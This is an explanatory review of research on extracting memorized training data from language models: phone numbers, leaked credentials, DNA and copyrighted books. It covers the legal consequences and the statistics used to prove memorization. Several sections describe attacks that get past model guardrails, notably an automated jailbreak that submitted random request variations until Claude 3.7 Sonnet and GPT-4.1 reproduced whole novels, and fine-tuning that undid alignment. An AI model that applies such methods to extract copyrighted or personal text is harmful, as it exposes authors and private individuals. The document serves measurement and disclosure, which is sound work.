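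Targeted attacks succeed more often when the attacker has the text that came before a personal detail in the training data, as in the two GPT-J tests in the table. But someone who has the 200 tokens before a phone number usually has the page that contains it, so these results are better evidence of what the model has memorized than of what a stranger could steal. When given only names, GPT-J got almost none of the Enron phone numbers right.

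Researchers often test attacks on the Enron emails because they are real private correspondence. A US energy regulator released them in 2003 while investigating the company, without the employees' consent. But researchers have since copied the archive into many datasets, so these emails probably appear in training data more often than most people's do. Results from Enron may therefore exaggerate the risk to an ordinary person whose messages appear there once.

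### Models fine-tuned on private records

The risk is higher when a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, such as customer messages or medical notes. Fine-tuning datasets are small, and developers usually train on them several times. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, cite an experiment by Ramakrishnan and Balaji in which fine-tuning raised memorization from 0–5% to 60–75%.

Wang and Asokan found the same effect on contact details. LLaDA-8B could restore hardly any of them before fine-tuning. They used public emails to avoid exposing anyone, but the method doesn't require public emails.

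An attacker still needs access to the fine-tuned model. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient records and keeps it on its own network, an attacker would most likely be a member of staff. But if the hospital uses the same model in a chatbot for patients, any patient can try to extract other patients' records.

### Credentials and code

Programmers sometimes leave passwords or API keys (strings that let a program use a private or paid service) in code they upload to GitHub, and coding assistants are trained on that code. Huang and colleagues deleted such credentials from files and asked two commercial assistants to fill in the gaps.

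Researchers used 900 prompts to collect 2,702 strings from GitHub Copilot and 129 from Amazon CodeWhisperer that were formatted like credentials and passed filters for obvious fakes. At least 3.6% of the Copilot strings (about 100) and 5.4% of the CodeWhisperer strings (about 7) matched text on GitHub, and two credentials still worked.

The large numbers are therefore mostly counts of plausible strings, many of which the assistants probably invented. At least two of the credentials worked, and the true number could be higher, because the researchers tried only those they could check without touching anything sensitive.

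Mireshghallah and Li cite a scan in which the company Truffle Security found about 12,000 working API keys and passwords in one month's archive from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that many developers use for training. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page, and repetition makes memorization more likely. The scan didn't test model outputs, so it doesn't show that any model leaks these credentials.

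A leaked credential is also easier to deal with than most personal data, such as a home address, because its owner can cancel it and make the memorized copy useless.

Ordinary source code can be recovered too. Of the GPT-2 passages, 31 contained code, and Carlini and colleagues recovered an entire file of 1,450 lines by extending one of them. Companies may be more concerned about an assistant inserting someone else's licensed code into their products without attribution than about the code's secrecy.

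### DNA from a genomic model

A genomic language model works like other language models but predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence. One such model, Evo 2, was trained on more than 8.8 trillion letters of public data. Mao and colleagues tested whether its 7-billion-parameter version would reproduce long stretches of that data.

Researchers gave a language model 300 or 500 letters of DNA and had it generate up to 30 continuations, each 5,000 letters long. A model that is guessing should produce a different continuation each time, so they searched the outputs alone for groups of nearly identical continuations. They then compared these groups with part of the training data.

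They found 888 such groups across 304 runs. Of these, 85 matched at least 500 letters of a training sequence with 99% identity, and 45 matched at least 1,000. The longest matches covered the full 5,000 letters.

Long matches are weaker evidence of memorization in DNA than in English prose because related organisms share long stretches of nearly identical DNA. A continuation that matches one training record may therefore come from a relative. The researchers first removed repetitive sequences and those that matched several records, which left 22 recoveries from 14 regions. They then checked for close relatives in the collection that had supplied the prompts. Discarding recoveries with a relative at least 99% identical left 11, and lowering the threshold to 98% left four, from two regions.

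Evo 2 has probably memorized some sequences, but the clear cases are few, given that a standard run aimed for 9,000 continuations. The sequences came from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria exchange, so they exposed no one's private data. The test would need to change for a model trained on patients' genomes, because any two people's genomes are more than 99% identical, and a 99% match wouldn't show whose DNA the model had produced.

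### Books from open-weight models

With books, the question is usually how much of a particular title a model has memorized. An author can learn little about one novel from averages over a whole training set, so Cooper and colleagues measured memorization along the full length of each of the 200 books they studied.

The researchers divided the book into overlapping 100-token windows, starting a new one every 10 characters. *The Great Gatsby* had about 27,000 windows. For each window, they used the first 50 tokens as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries.

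Llama 3.1 70B memorized a few books almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. To confirm the Harry Potter result, researchers gave the model the first few words of the first chapter, and it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

That experiment used a base model with no guardrails, and the researchers ran it themselves, so they could choose how each token was picked. Users of a company's chatbot have neither advantage.

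### Books from four commercial models

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from the commercial models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven were in copyright in the US, and the other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, were in the public domain. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, so the sample favored extraction.

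In the first stage of the attack, the researchers gave the model part of a book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. They went on to the second stage only if the reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the text they expected. They then repeatedly asked for more, without supplying any more of the book, until the model returned a refusal or a phrase marking the end, or until they reached a limit on requests.

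The researchers extracted book text from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 without a jailbreak. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, they used an automated jailbreak that submits random variations of a request until one succeeds, with a limit of 10,000 attempts per book.

The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel. Recall is the share of the book extracted near-verbatim and in order, counting only blocks of at least 100 words.

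| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Recall | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The paper's detailed results give slightly lower recall for the same runs: 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%. The costs cover only the second stage, though the researchers describe the jailbreak as cheap. Claude was expensive mainly because each request included the conversation so far, so the run used about 29 million input tokens to get 118,000 output tokens.

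Harry Potter was atypical, since 34 of the 45 runs in the detailed results, which cover 12 books, recovered about 10% or less of the text. Claude accounted for eight of the other 11 runs. It reproduced over 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, 70% of *The Hobbit*, and about a third each of *The Hunger Games* and the fourth Harry Potter novel, but only 2% of *Beloved* and 0.1% of *Catch-22*. Neither Gemini nor Grok recovered more than 15% of any book except the first Harry Potter novel.

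A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok was about 3,700 words, and the 4.0% of Harry Potter recovered from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200. Much of the remaining output was not copied, but the researchers noticed that it often reused the books' characters and plots, which copyright may also protect.

The thirteenth book, a romance called *The Duchess War*, failed at the first stage with every model. So did the negative control, a novel published on July 31, 2025, long after the models' training data ended. The control's failure makes it unlikely that the method produces convincing text from books the models have never seen.

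### Interpreting the differences between the models

These results can't be used to rank the four models. The settings differed between models, the researchers usually report the best run for each, and they didn't try the jailbreak on Gemini or Grok, where it might have changed the results.

GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it always refused to continue at some point, which ended the run. When the researchers restarted at each chapter, supplying its first sentence and retrying after refusals, they recovered more of the books, so the model did contain some of the text missing from the original runs. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one. In an early trial on ChatGPT's website, the researchers also extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they couldn't do reliably through the API.

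The researchers informed all four companies on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By November 29, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat website. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems.

All four models date from 2025, and their successors may have memorized different books and have stronger guardrails. The companies can also change a model's filters without renaming it, so even for these four the results apply only to the weeks of the experiment.

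### Books from fine-tuned commercial models

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. In one version, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by other authors.

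Fine-tuned models reportedly reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, including single passages of over 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row.

Cooper disputes the 85–90% figure. The figure includes any match of five words or more, while researchers normally require about 37 words to attribute a match to memorization. The prompts also summarized the passages that the models were supposed to recall, so a capable model could reproduce many short phrases just by putting the names and events back into sentences. Cooper accepts that the longest passages are genuine extraction.

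A breakdown by length supports much of this criticism. In the runs where Liu and colleagues tested authors outside the fine-tuning data, 76.6% of the words they counted were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. These long matches cover roughly 3% of the average book. But in GPT-4o's outputs, they covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. The objection about short matches therefore doesn't undermine the finding for those books, even if it does for the average book.

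They also tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose base and aligned versions are both public. The base model produced up to 2,680 consecutive words of a book. By the disputed measure, coverage reached 92% in the base model, fell to 10.5–24.5% in the aligned model, and rose to 49.7–80.3% after fine-tuning. These percentages may be too high, but the pattern fits the evidence from ChatGPT that alignment hides memorized text without removing it.

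The long passages may also help show where the companies got the books. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match in two web collections totaling over 8 trillion tokens, but only about 13% of these passages were still missing when the search ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation. Of the 81 books, 80 were in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books. Liu and colleagues consider these results strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies, though the looser search makes that evidence weaker than it sounds.

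This method is an impractical way to read a novel for free. An attacker would need the book to write the summaries and put the matching pieces in order. The models produced 100 versions of every excerpt, and Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o part of the experiment alone cost between $11,500 and $14,400, or about $140 to $180 per book.

### Why ease of prompting matters in copyright law

Copyright cases about language models raise three separate questions: whether a company may train on a protected work, whether the trained model is a copy of the work, and whether the model's outputs are copies. The effort needed to extract a book matters mostly for the third question, but it can affect the others.

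In the US, AI companies rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* ruled that training a language model could be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the authors who sued in both cases had no compelling evidence that the models would output substantial parts of their books. Such evidence now exists for some books and models.

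The legal weight of extracting a book will depend partly on how ordinary the prompts were, because one factor in fair use is whether the copying harms the market for the original. A reader who can get three quarters of a novel from Gemini for $2.44, just by asking, might conceivably not buy it. Very few people would spend $120 and write a program to jailbreak Claude for a book they could buy for a fraction of that. Cooper and colleagues note that there are "easier and more effective ways to pirate a book" than their own method, which is much cheaper than jailbreaking Claude.

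Courts approved Google's scanning of millions of books partly because its security kept users from reading more than short extracts. The US Copyright Office wrote in May 2025 that effective guardrails on a model's output should likewise count in the developer's favor. Liu and colleagues argue that a company can't rely on guardrails that fine-tuning removes. That seems too strict, since no safeguard is perfect and the attacker in their study had to retrain the model. A company whose chatbot continues a novel on request has a much weaker defense.

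If the model itself counts as a copy, the developer may be liable even if nobody can extract the text. Cooper and colleagues note that US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which in principle could include a model. But their results could also make it harder for authors to sue as a group. A model may have memorized almost all of one author's novel and none of another's, so the two authors would have different claims.

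### GEMA's cases and the British ruling

A German court has treated memorization as copying. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that both the memorized lyrics in the model and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright. GEMA had obtained the lyrics with simple prompts, and the court held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the answers. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026.

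The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying six songs for training, memorizing them in the model, offering that model to the public and producing the outputs. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which stores a recognizable song without keeping every detail of the recording. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

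The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided in November 2025. It found that the model did not store its training images and was therefore not an infringing copy. The two courts considered different evidence and different kinds of model, but they also disagree about what it means for a model to contain a work.

If the Munich court's view prevails, the ease of extraction will matter less to whether the model infringes, because a difficult extraction proves memorization just as well as an easy one. It will still matter to who is responsible for the output, because a user who defeats several guardrails to get a song's lyrics is in a different position from one who just asks for them.

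Liu and colleagues point out that a company can train a model in a country with permissive laws and then offer it elsewhere. If the model contains copies of protected works, offering it in a stricter country may make the model subject to that country's law.

### Memorized personal data under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, including information already on the web. It does not cover anonymous data, so a developer would have far fewer obligations if its trained model counted as anonymous.

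The European Data Protection Board (2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must be very unlikely to reveal the personal data it was trained on, whether someone extracts the data deliberately or gets it by accident through ordinary questions. Regulators should consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

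Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models don't store personal data, although their outputs can contain it. That position is hard to reconcile with the extraction experiments, at least for models that reproduce a phone number exactly.

Under the Board's test, cost and prior knowledge matter. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT required $200, an ordinary account and no information about the victims, so a regulator could reasonably expect someone to use it. An attack that requires the original text around each phone number is less likely in practice and may reveal nothing new.

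If a model contains personal data, the people concerned may have a right to have it corrected or erased. The developer can easily delete a phone number from the training data, but has no simple way to find it in the weights and remove it. An output filter can stop a chatbot from printing the number, but the model will still have it memorized.

### Whether memorization gets too much attention

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have focused on the wrong privacy problems. They had GPT-4.1 classify 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 92% fell into two categories.

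Only about half of that 92%, or 48.4% of all the papers, covered leaks of training data, including work on related topics such as model theft and on defenses such as training methods that limit memorization. The other 43.6% dealt with protecting users' data from the companies that process it, for example through encryption. The remaining 8% of the papers covered leaks through AI agents, which can pass private documents to outsiders, and the use of models to work out or look up facts about people.

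In January 2025, security researchers found an open database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek, with over a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. A month later, a breach at the chatbot service OmniGPT exposed more than 34 million messages. Users of xAI's Grok made over 370,000 conversations searchable on the web by pressing a share button. By comparison, the attack on ChatGPT by Nasr and colleagues produced memorized personal data in about 2,500 of the 15,000 outputs they checked. They confirmed that the data was memorized by finding the same details in public web text.

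These incidents are examples and do not show how often each kind of leak occurs. A company or a journalist can discover an open database, but a successful extraction looks like any other conversation and may never be discovered. The number of papers on a problem is also only a rough measure of how neglected it is. Conversations leak through careless security and confusing buttons, which more papers on encryption would not necessarily fix.

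For most people today, the larger risk is probably what happens to their conversations with chatbots. A private person's details may appear in the training data only once or twice, and attackers have had little success with names alone. Popular novels, however, appear many times in training data, and Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of two copyrighted novels from Claude. Mireshghallah and Li therefore go too far when they suggest that verbatim memorization from a model's original training poses no significant copyright risk.

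The two problems may also become harder to separate. In September 2025, Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, and Mireshghallah and Li report that other major providers had similar defaults. They consider memorization a real danger in this later training, which often includes users' data. A company can close an open database within hours of finding it, but it can't take back the released weights of a model that has memorized the same conversations.

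## How to show that an output came from training data

A match between a chatbot's output and a known text does not prove memorization. The text may have been predictable or already in the prompt, or the model may have made up something that happens to be real, such as a phone number that belongs to somebody.

An output can match training data without coming from it. In the simplest case, a user types "repeat after me" and then a paragraph from a novel, and the chatbot prints the paragraph word for word, giving it a probability close to 1. The novel may well be in the training data, but the model copied the words from the prompt and would have done the same if the novel had not been in the training data.

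A good test keeps the text out of the prompt and shows that the model assigns the text a higher probability than a similar model that was never trained on it.

### The 50-token test

The most common test is a prefix attack with fixed lengths. The model receives 50 tokens from a training document and must reproduce the next 50 exactly, choosing the most likely token at each step. Academic studies and developers' reports on new models both use this test.

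The longer the match between an output and a training document, the less likely it is to be a coincidence, because each extra word multiplies the number of possible texts. Suppose a model was not trained on a passage but predicts each of its tokens correctly half the time. It will get five tokens in a row right about 3% of the time, and 50 in a row about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

The test is limited because it gives only a yes or no. If the correct token has a probability of 40% at one step and a wrong token has 60%, a model that always takes the most likely token will fail every time, but a chatbot that samples from the probabilities would pick the correct token in two out of five attempts on average.

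### Counting repeated attempts

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes or no with a probability. If *q* is the chance that one attempt produces the exact continuation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A researcher chooses a number of attempts and a required chance of success, and counts a passage as extractable if the chance of producing it at least once in that many attempts meets the requirement. If the chance of producing it in a single attempt, *q*, is 1%, an attacker needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of success. If *q* is 0.1%, the attacker needs 2,995.

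Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate *q* with the product formula, without generating anything. This works even when *q* is far too small to estimate by sampling.

Many commercial chatbots don't return these probabilities, so an outsider has to estimate *q* by sampling. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the outsider can say with 95% confidence that *q* is below about 0.3% for that prompt. That does not rule out memorization, since another prompt might produce the passage more often, and a passage with a *q* far below 0.3% may still be memorized.

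### Near-verbatim recall

Fifty-token tests suit short passages. They are awkward for a chatbot that reproduces most of a chapter, skips a sentence and carries on. For their study of commercial models, Ahmed and colleagues used a measure called near-verbatim recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

Here |*B*| is the number of words in the book, and *m* is the number of its words that the output reproduces in long, nearly unbroken blocks. A program finds *m* in three steps:

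1. Match. It finds blocks of identical words that appear in the same order in the output and the book.
2. Merge. It joins neighboring blocks when only a small difference separates them, so that one changed word doesn't split a long passage in two.
3. Filter. It discards blocks that are still short. In the final count, a block must have at least 100 words.

For example, a chatbot reproduces words 1 to 70 of a 1,000-word story, adds a stray word, and continues with words 71 to 150. Later it reproduces words 401 to 430 and 601 to 720. The program joins the first two blocks into one of 150 words and discards the block of 30. That leaves *m* = 150 + 120 = 270, and a recall of 27%.

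Without merging, the program would have treated the opening as two short blocks and discarded both, and recall would have been 12%. Recall would have been 30% without filtering. The 30-word block may well be memorized too, but the measure excludes it as a precaution.

Recall measures how much of the book the model reproduced, not how much of the output was copied, so the chatbot in the example could have written 10,000 other words without changing its score. Recall also has no built-in false-positive rate, which is why Ahmed and colleagues tried the same method on a novel published after the models were trained.

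### Matched comparisons

Running a test on text the model can't have seen is called a negative control, and any success there is a false positive. A weaker control uses the same text with a different model, as Carlini and colleagues did when they gave the same openings to GPT-2. This is hard to do for popular books, because nearly every large model has probably trained on them.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turned the negative control into a formal procedure in July 2026. They score the suspected training text and a set of comparable unseen texts in the same way, usually by the probability *q*. The unseen texts' scores show how high a score can get without memorization. They use those scores to set a threshold and claim memorization only for texts that score above it.

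For a single passage tested against *N* unseen ones, the evidence takes the form of a conformal p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages scoring at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

If the model never trained on the suspected passage, and the passage is otherwise the same kind of text as the unseen ones, then it is equally likely to land in any of the *N* + 1 places in the ranking. The p-value is the chance, under these assumptions, that the passage would rank at least as high as it did.

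Say a researcher has 999 unseen passages, and four of them score at least as high as the suspected one. Then *p* = 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The researcher can claim that the model memorized the passage if they accept a false-positive rate of 1%, but not if they insist on 0.1%. With 999 unseen passages, *p* can't fall below 0.1%, so a stricter claim requires more unseen text.

The false-positive rate applies to each passage tested. Someone who tests 5,000 unmemorized passages at a 1% rate should expect to flag about 50 of them. To estimate how much of a whole collection is memorized, Cooper and colleagues therefore subtract:

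$$M = G - F$$

*G* is the share of training passages that score above the threshold, and *F* is the false-positive rate. The result, *M*, is a lower bound because some memorized passages score below the threshold.

### Short and long matches on Wikipedia

The researchers tried this on OLMo 2 32B, an open base model whose training data ended in December 2023. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and that cutoff, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it generate either the next 10 or the next 50, choosing the most likely token each time.

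| Continuation | Exact matches, training passages | False-positive floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 points |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70 points |

The test flags 7.54% of training passages as memorized, but it also flags unseen text 24% as often. About a quarter of the apparent extraction is therefore not evidence of memorization, and a study that tested only training passages would have counted it. The comparison can't identify which matches are false.

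For 50 tokens, the floor is (1 + 1)/5,001, or 0.04%, because one of the 5,000 unseen passages matched. The model had probably seen the matching text after all, so the true floor is lower.

Short continuations reveal more memorization, as in the table, only when a high false-positive rate is accepted. When the researchers scored passages by probability and held false positives to about 0.1%, they found memorization in 2.64% of the passages with 50-token continuations and in only 1.06% with 10-token ones.

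A model can assign a probability close to 1 to the next 10 tokens of a text it has never seen. To keep false positives rare, the researchers had to set the probability threshold at 0.95 for 10-token continuations, but only 0.0000089 for 50-token continuations. The ordinary 50-token test requires the correct token to be the most likely one at every step, so it misses passages that exceed this much lower threshold.

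The method depends on how well the two sets of passages match. Entries from 2024 may contain new names and events that make them harder to predict, which would set the floor too low and overstate memorization. If the 2024 entries quote older text, the floor rises and the method understates memorization.

### Thresholds for whole books

An author usually wants to know about one book, which isn't a random sample. For this case, Cooper and colleagues compared a book with a newer one by the same author, as described earlier. They set the threshold at the highest score of any 50-token passage in the newer book and measured how much of the older book scored above it.

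The researchers first had to clean the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which is likely to be in any large training set. If the poem had been left in, the threshold would have been based on memorized text. They removed a passage only if they could confirm by web search that it came from an older source.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from about 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They are this small because a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Fifty tokens at an average of 29% each give about 10⁻²⁷, and at an average of 10% each they give 10⁻⁵⁰. A passage can therefore be far more probable than any unseen passage by the same author and still be too improbable to ever appear in an output.

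The researchers also asked how much of each book would remain if they made the threshold 100,000 times higher.

| Book | Above the threshold | Above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

Most of the memorized text also passes the higher threshold, so the results don't depend on the exact threshold. The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, was in the training data like the others, but only one of its passages scored above its threshold, and its scores were almost the same as those of the unseen book. Reassuringly, the method does not find memorization in every book the model trained on.

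The evidence is still less formal than the evidence from Wikipedia, because it has no certified false-positive rate. The threshold is the highest score in one newer book, and a different newer book might have produced a higher one. Some authors have no newer book. For Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, a researcher would have to use other mysteries or general English prose as the comparison and make a more cautious claim.

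Because the thresholds are so low, Cooper and colleagues want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that scores above the threshold and that an attacker has a high chance of producing within a realistic number of attempts. For a 95% chance within 100,000 attempts, *q* has to be at least about 0.003%.

The comparison also answers the old objection to extraction research that a program choosing words at random will eventually print any text. The right baseline is a fluent model that hasn't seen the text. If the most likely unseen passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹ and a memorized one comes out once in 100 attempts, the memorized passage is 10¹⁹ times more likely, too large a difference to attribute seriously to luck.

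Other researchers have argued that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can complete text they never explicitly trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies of that text may have been in the training data. This seems right, but it also shows how hard it is to be certain that any text is unseen.

### The dispute over fine-tuned models

The largest disagreement about false positives is over Liu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper published a critique after people involved in or considering copyright lawsuits asked about using the study as evidence.

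Liu and colleagues split each book into excerpts and had GPT-4o summarize each one in about half its length. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 versions of each excerpt from its summary. A program compared each version with the entire book and marked every stretch of five or more matching words, then unmarked any stretch of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt. A book's coverage is the percentage of its words still marked after pooling all the versions.

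This measure is much looser than near-verbatim recall. A 20-word sentence counts as fully covered if four versions each reproduce a different five of its words, even though none contains the whole sentence.

#### Five-word matches

Cooper mainly objects that matches of five consecutive words are often coincidental. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, yet no version matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. Cooper accepts that short matches could in principle add up to good evidence, but only if researchers know how many would occur with books the model was not trained on.

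Cooper also complained that the study did not report how long the matches were. The current version does, and it includes several analyses relevant to the critique, though it doesn't cite it. In the breakdown described earlier, about three quarters of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, but those models were tested on authors outside the fine-tuning data. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on the same author, 89.8% of the covered words were in matches of that length. Only 1.7% were in matches of 50 words or more, which made up about 0.6% of the average book.

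Some books are clear exceptions. Besides the novels already mentioned, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced matches of at least 50 words covering 41.6% of *Sapiens*. Neither side disputes the longest passages, which run to about 460 words.

#### Summaries in the prompt

The other objection is that, as with "repeat after me", a detailed summary can give the model much of the wording it is supposed to remember.

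For example, a novel might contain the words "Ada carried the lamp down to the cellar", and its summary might read "Ada, who is holding a lamp, goes down the stone steps to the cellar". Given this summary, a model that has never seen the novel might well write the original words. The summary and the novel share no five-word stretch, so the program removes nothing and counts all eight words as memorized. Cooper found in the released code that GPT-4o also had instructions to use every sentence of the summary, in order, without skipping a detail.

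Liu and colleagues checked whether closer summaries led to more copying. The average summary contained 57% of the proper nouns in its excerpt and about 20% of the other substantial words. They compared these two measures of similarity and two others with the longest match for each excerpt, across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model. All the correlations were close to zero, with a maximum of 0.082.

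This is good evidence that the summaries did not supply the long passages. It is weaker evidence for the short ones, because the analysis used only the longest match for each excerpt. The five-to-nine-word matches that make up most of the coverage could still depend on the summaries.

A better argument for the study is that models often reproduced text from a part of the book they had not been asked about. Among matches longer than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek-V3.1's came from an excerpt other than the one in the prompt. These matches can't have leaked from the prompt, because a summary of one scene can't supply 20 consecutive words from another.

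#### The missing control

Cooper's remedy is to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Liu and colleagues did not do this, but they ran other comparisons, which the table shows next to the main results. The rows cover different sets of books, and the figures for synthetic stories come from only one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*.

| Comparison | Coverage by matches of five or more words |
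|---|---|
| A book and an unrelated book | 0.9% |
| A book and a fine-tuned model's text for an unrelated book | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning, given summaries of the book | 7.4% |
| Models fine-tuned on synthetic stories | 19.4% to 28.2% |
| Models fine-tuned on the same author | 35.2% |
| Models fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami, tested on other authors | 48.5% |

Liu and colleagues treat the first two rows as the level expected from chance alone, and note that their main results are far higher. But the 11.1% comes from text written from summaries of a different book, so it measures how often stock phrases coincide and leaves out any help from a summary of the right book. A proper control would include that help and would probably give a higher figure.

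Fine-tuned models writing about the wrong book also scored higher than the original GPT-4o writing about the right one. The comparison is imperfect because the sets of books differ, but it suggests that fine-tuning on novels makes a model's prose more like novels in general and raises the number of short matches even without memorization, which is one of Cooper's concerns.

The most disputed comparison is the control in which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories instead of real books. They found few long matches and took this as a sign that the task of expanding summaries does not cause the copying. For GPT-4o, this fine-tuning tripled coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4% while the longest match stayed at 18 words, so coverage can evidently rise a great deal with no other sign of memorization. Cooper objects that coverage of 19.4% can't be negligible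 in a control and also count as a fifth of a book in the main experiment.

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Liu and colleagues think this is because the models had already trained on Woolf, and training on her novels again reactivated other memorized books. The result also fits Cooper's alternative, since fine-tuning on Woolf also trains a model to write like a novelist.

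Coverage was higher for popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of ratings on Goodreads. Memorization would produce this pattern because text from popular books appears more often online. Bestsellers might also tend to have plain, predictable prose, but that seems unlikely to explain such a strong correlation on its own.

On balance, Cooper is right that the headline figure of 85–90% does not measure the share of a book that a model has memorized. The average across books is even less informative, and the long passages are much better evidence.

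The missing experiment would not be hard to design. *Sunrise on the Reaping* came out in 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Researchers could summarize it in the same way, give the summaries to the same fine-tuned model, and compare the model's coverage of the book with the 79.2% that GPT-4o reached on *The Hunger Games*. They would first have to remove the book's quotations from Poe.

### Phone numbers and other short items

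A phone number is only a few tokens long, so it cannot pass a test that requires a 50-token match. An exact match can still be convincing if someone knows the true value and can work out how often a guess would be right.

Suppose the prompt reveals the first six digits of a 10-digit number, leaving four to guess, and a researcher prompts the model once for each of 500 people. If the last four digits are random, guessing would produce an average of 0.05 correct answers, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 50,000. Three correct numbers would therefore be good evidence that the model had learned something, even though they are a tiny share of 500.

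A model can guess phone numbers correctly more often than chance without having learned anyone's personal number. People in one office may share a switchboard number, and a model that repeats it for everyone will be right several times. The prompt may also already contain the number, for instance in an earlier email quoted lower down. Researchers have to check for both before they count an output as a successful extraction.

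A researcher with access to token probabilities can calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the 10,000 possible endings for the four missing digits, then rank the true ending against the others as a baseline. If it comes first, the p-value is one in 10,000, by the same formula as for longer passages. This works even if the model would never print the number, but endings such as 0000 are more common in real numbers and can distort the ranking.

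Another comparison tests whether the model connects the number to the right person, using the real numbers of other people in the same archive as alternatives. A model that has memorized the numbers but not whose they are might give all of them a high probability after any employee's name. This leak is much less serious for someone worried about being identified.

Email addresses need a higher baseline because they often follow a rule, which lets a model guess them without having memorized them. Testing the model on employees who joined after the training data ended shows how often it guesses correctly. If it gets 40 of 100 addresses at a company right, but also gets 35 of 100 right for these later employees, memorization may account for only about five percentage points, and with samples this small, that difference could be chance.

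Passwords and access keys are the easiest case. A random string of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, so a single exact copy is strong evidence even though it is much shorter than 50 tokens. The chance of a coincidental match depends on how hard the text is to guess, and length is only a convenient substitute for that in ordinary prose.

A deployed chatbot may have found a correct answer by searching the web or reading notes from an earlier conversation, so the tester also has to turn those features off or use an interface without them. People can run this test on themselves by asking the chatbot for their own phone number.

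## How red teams calculate and compare success rates

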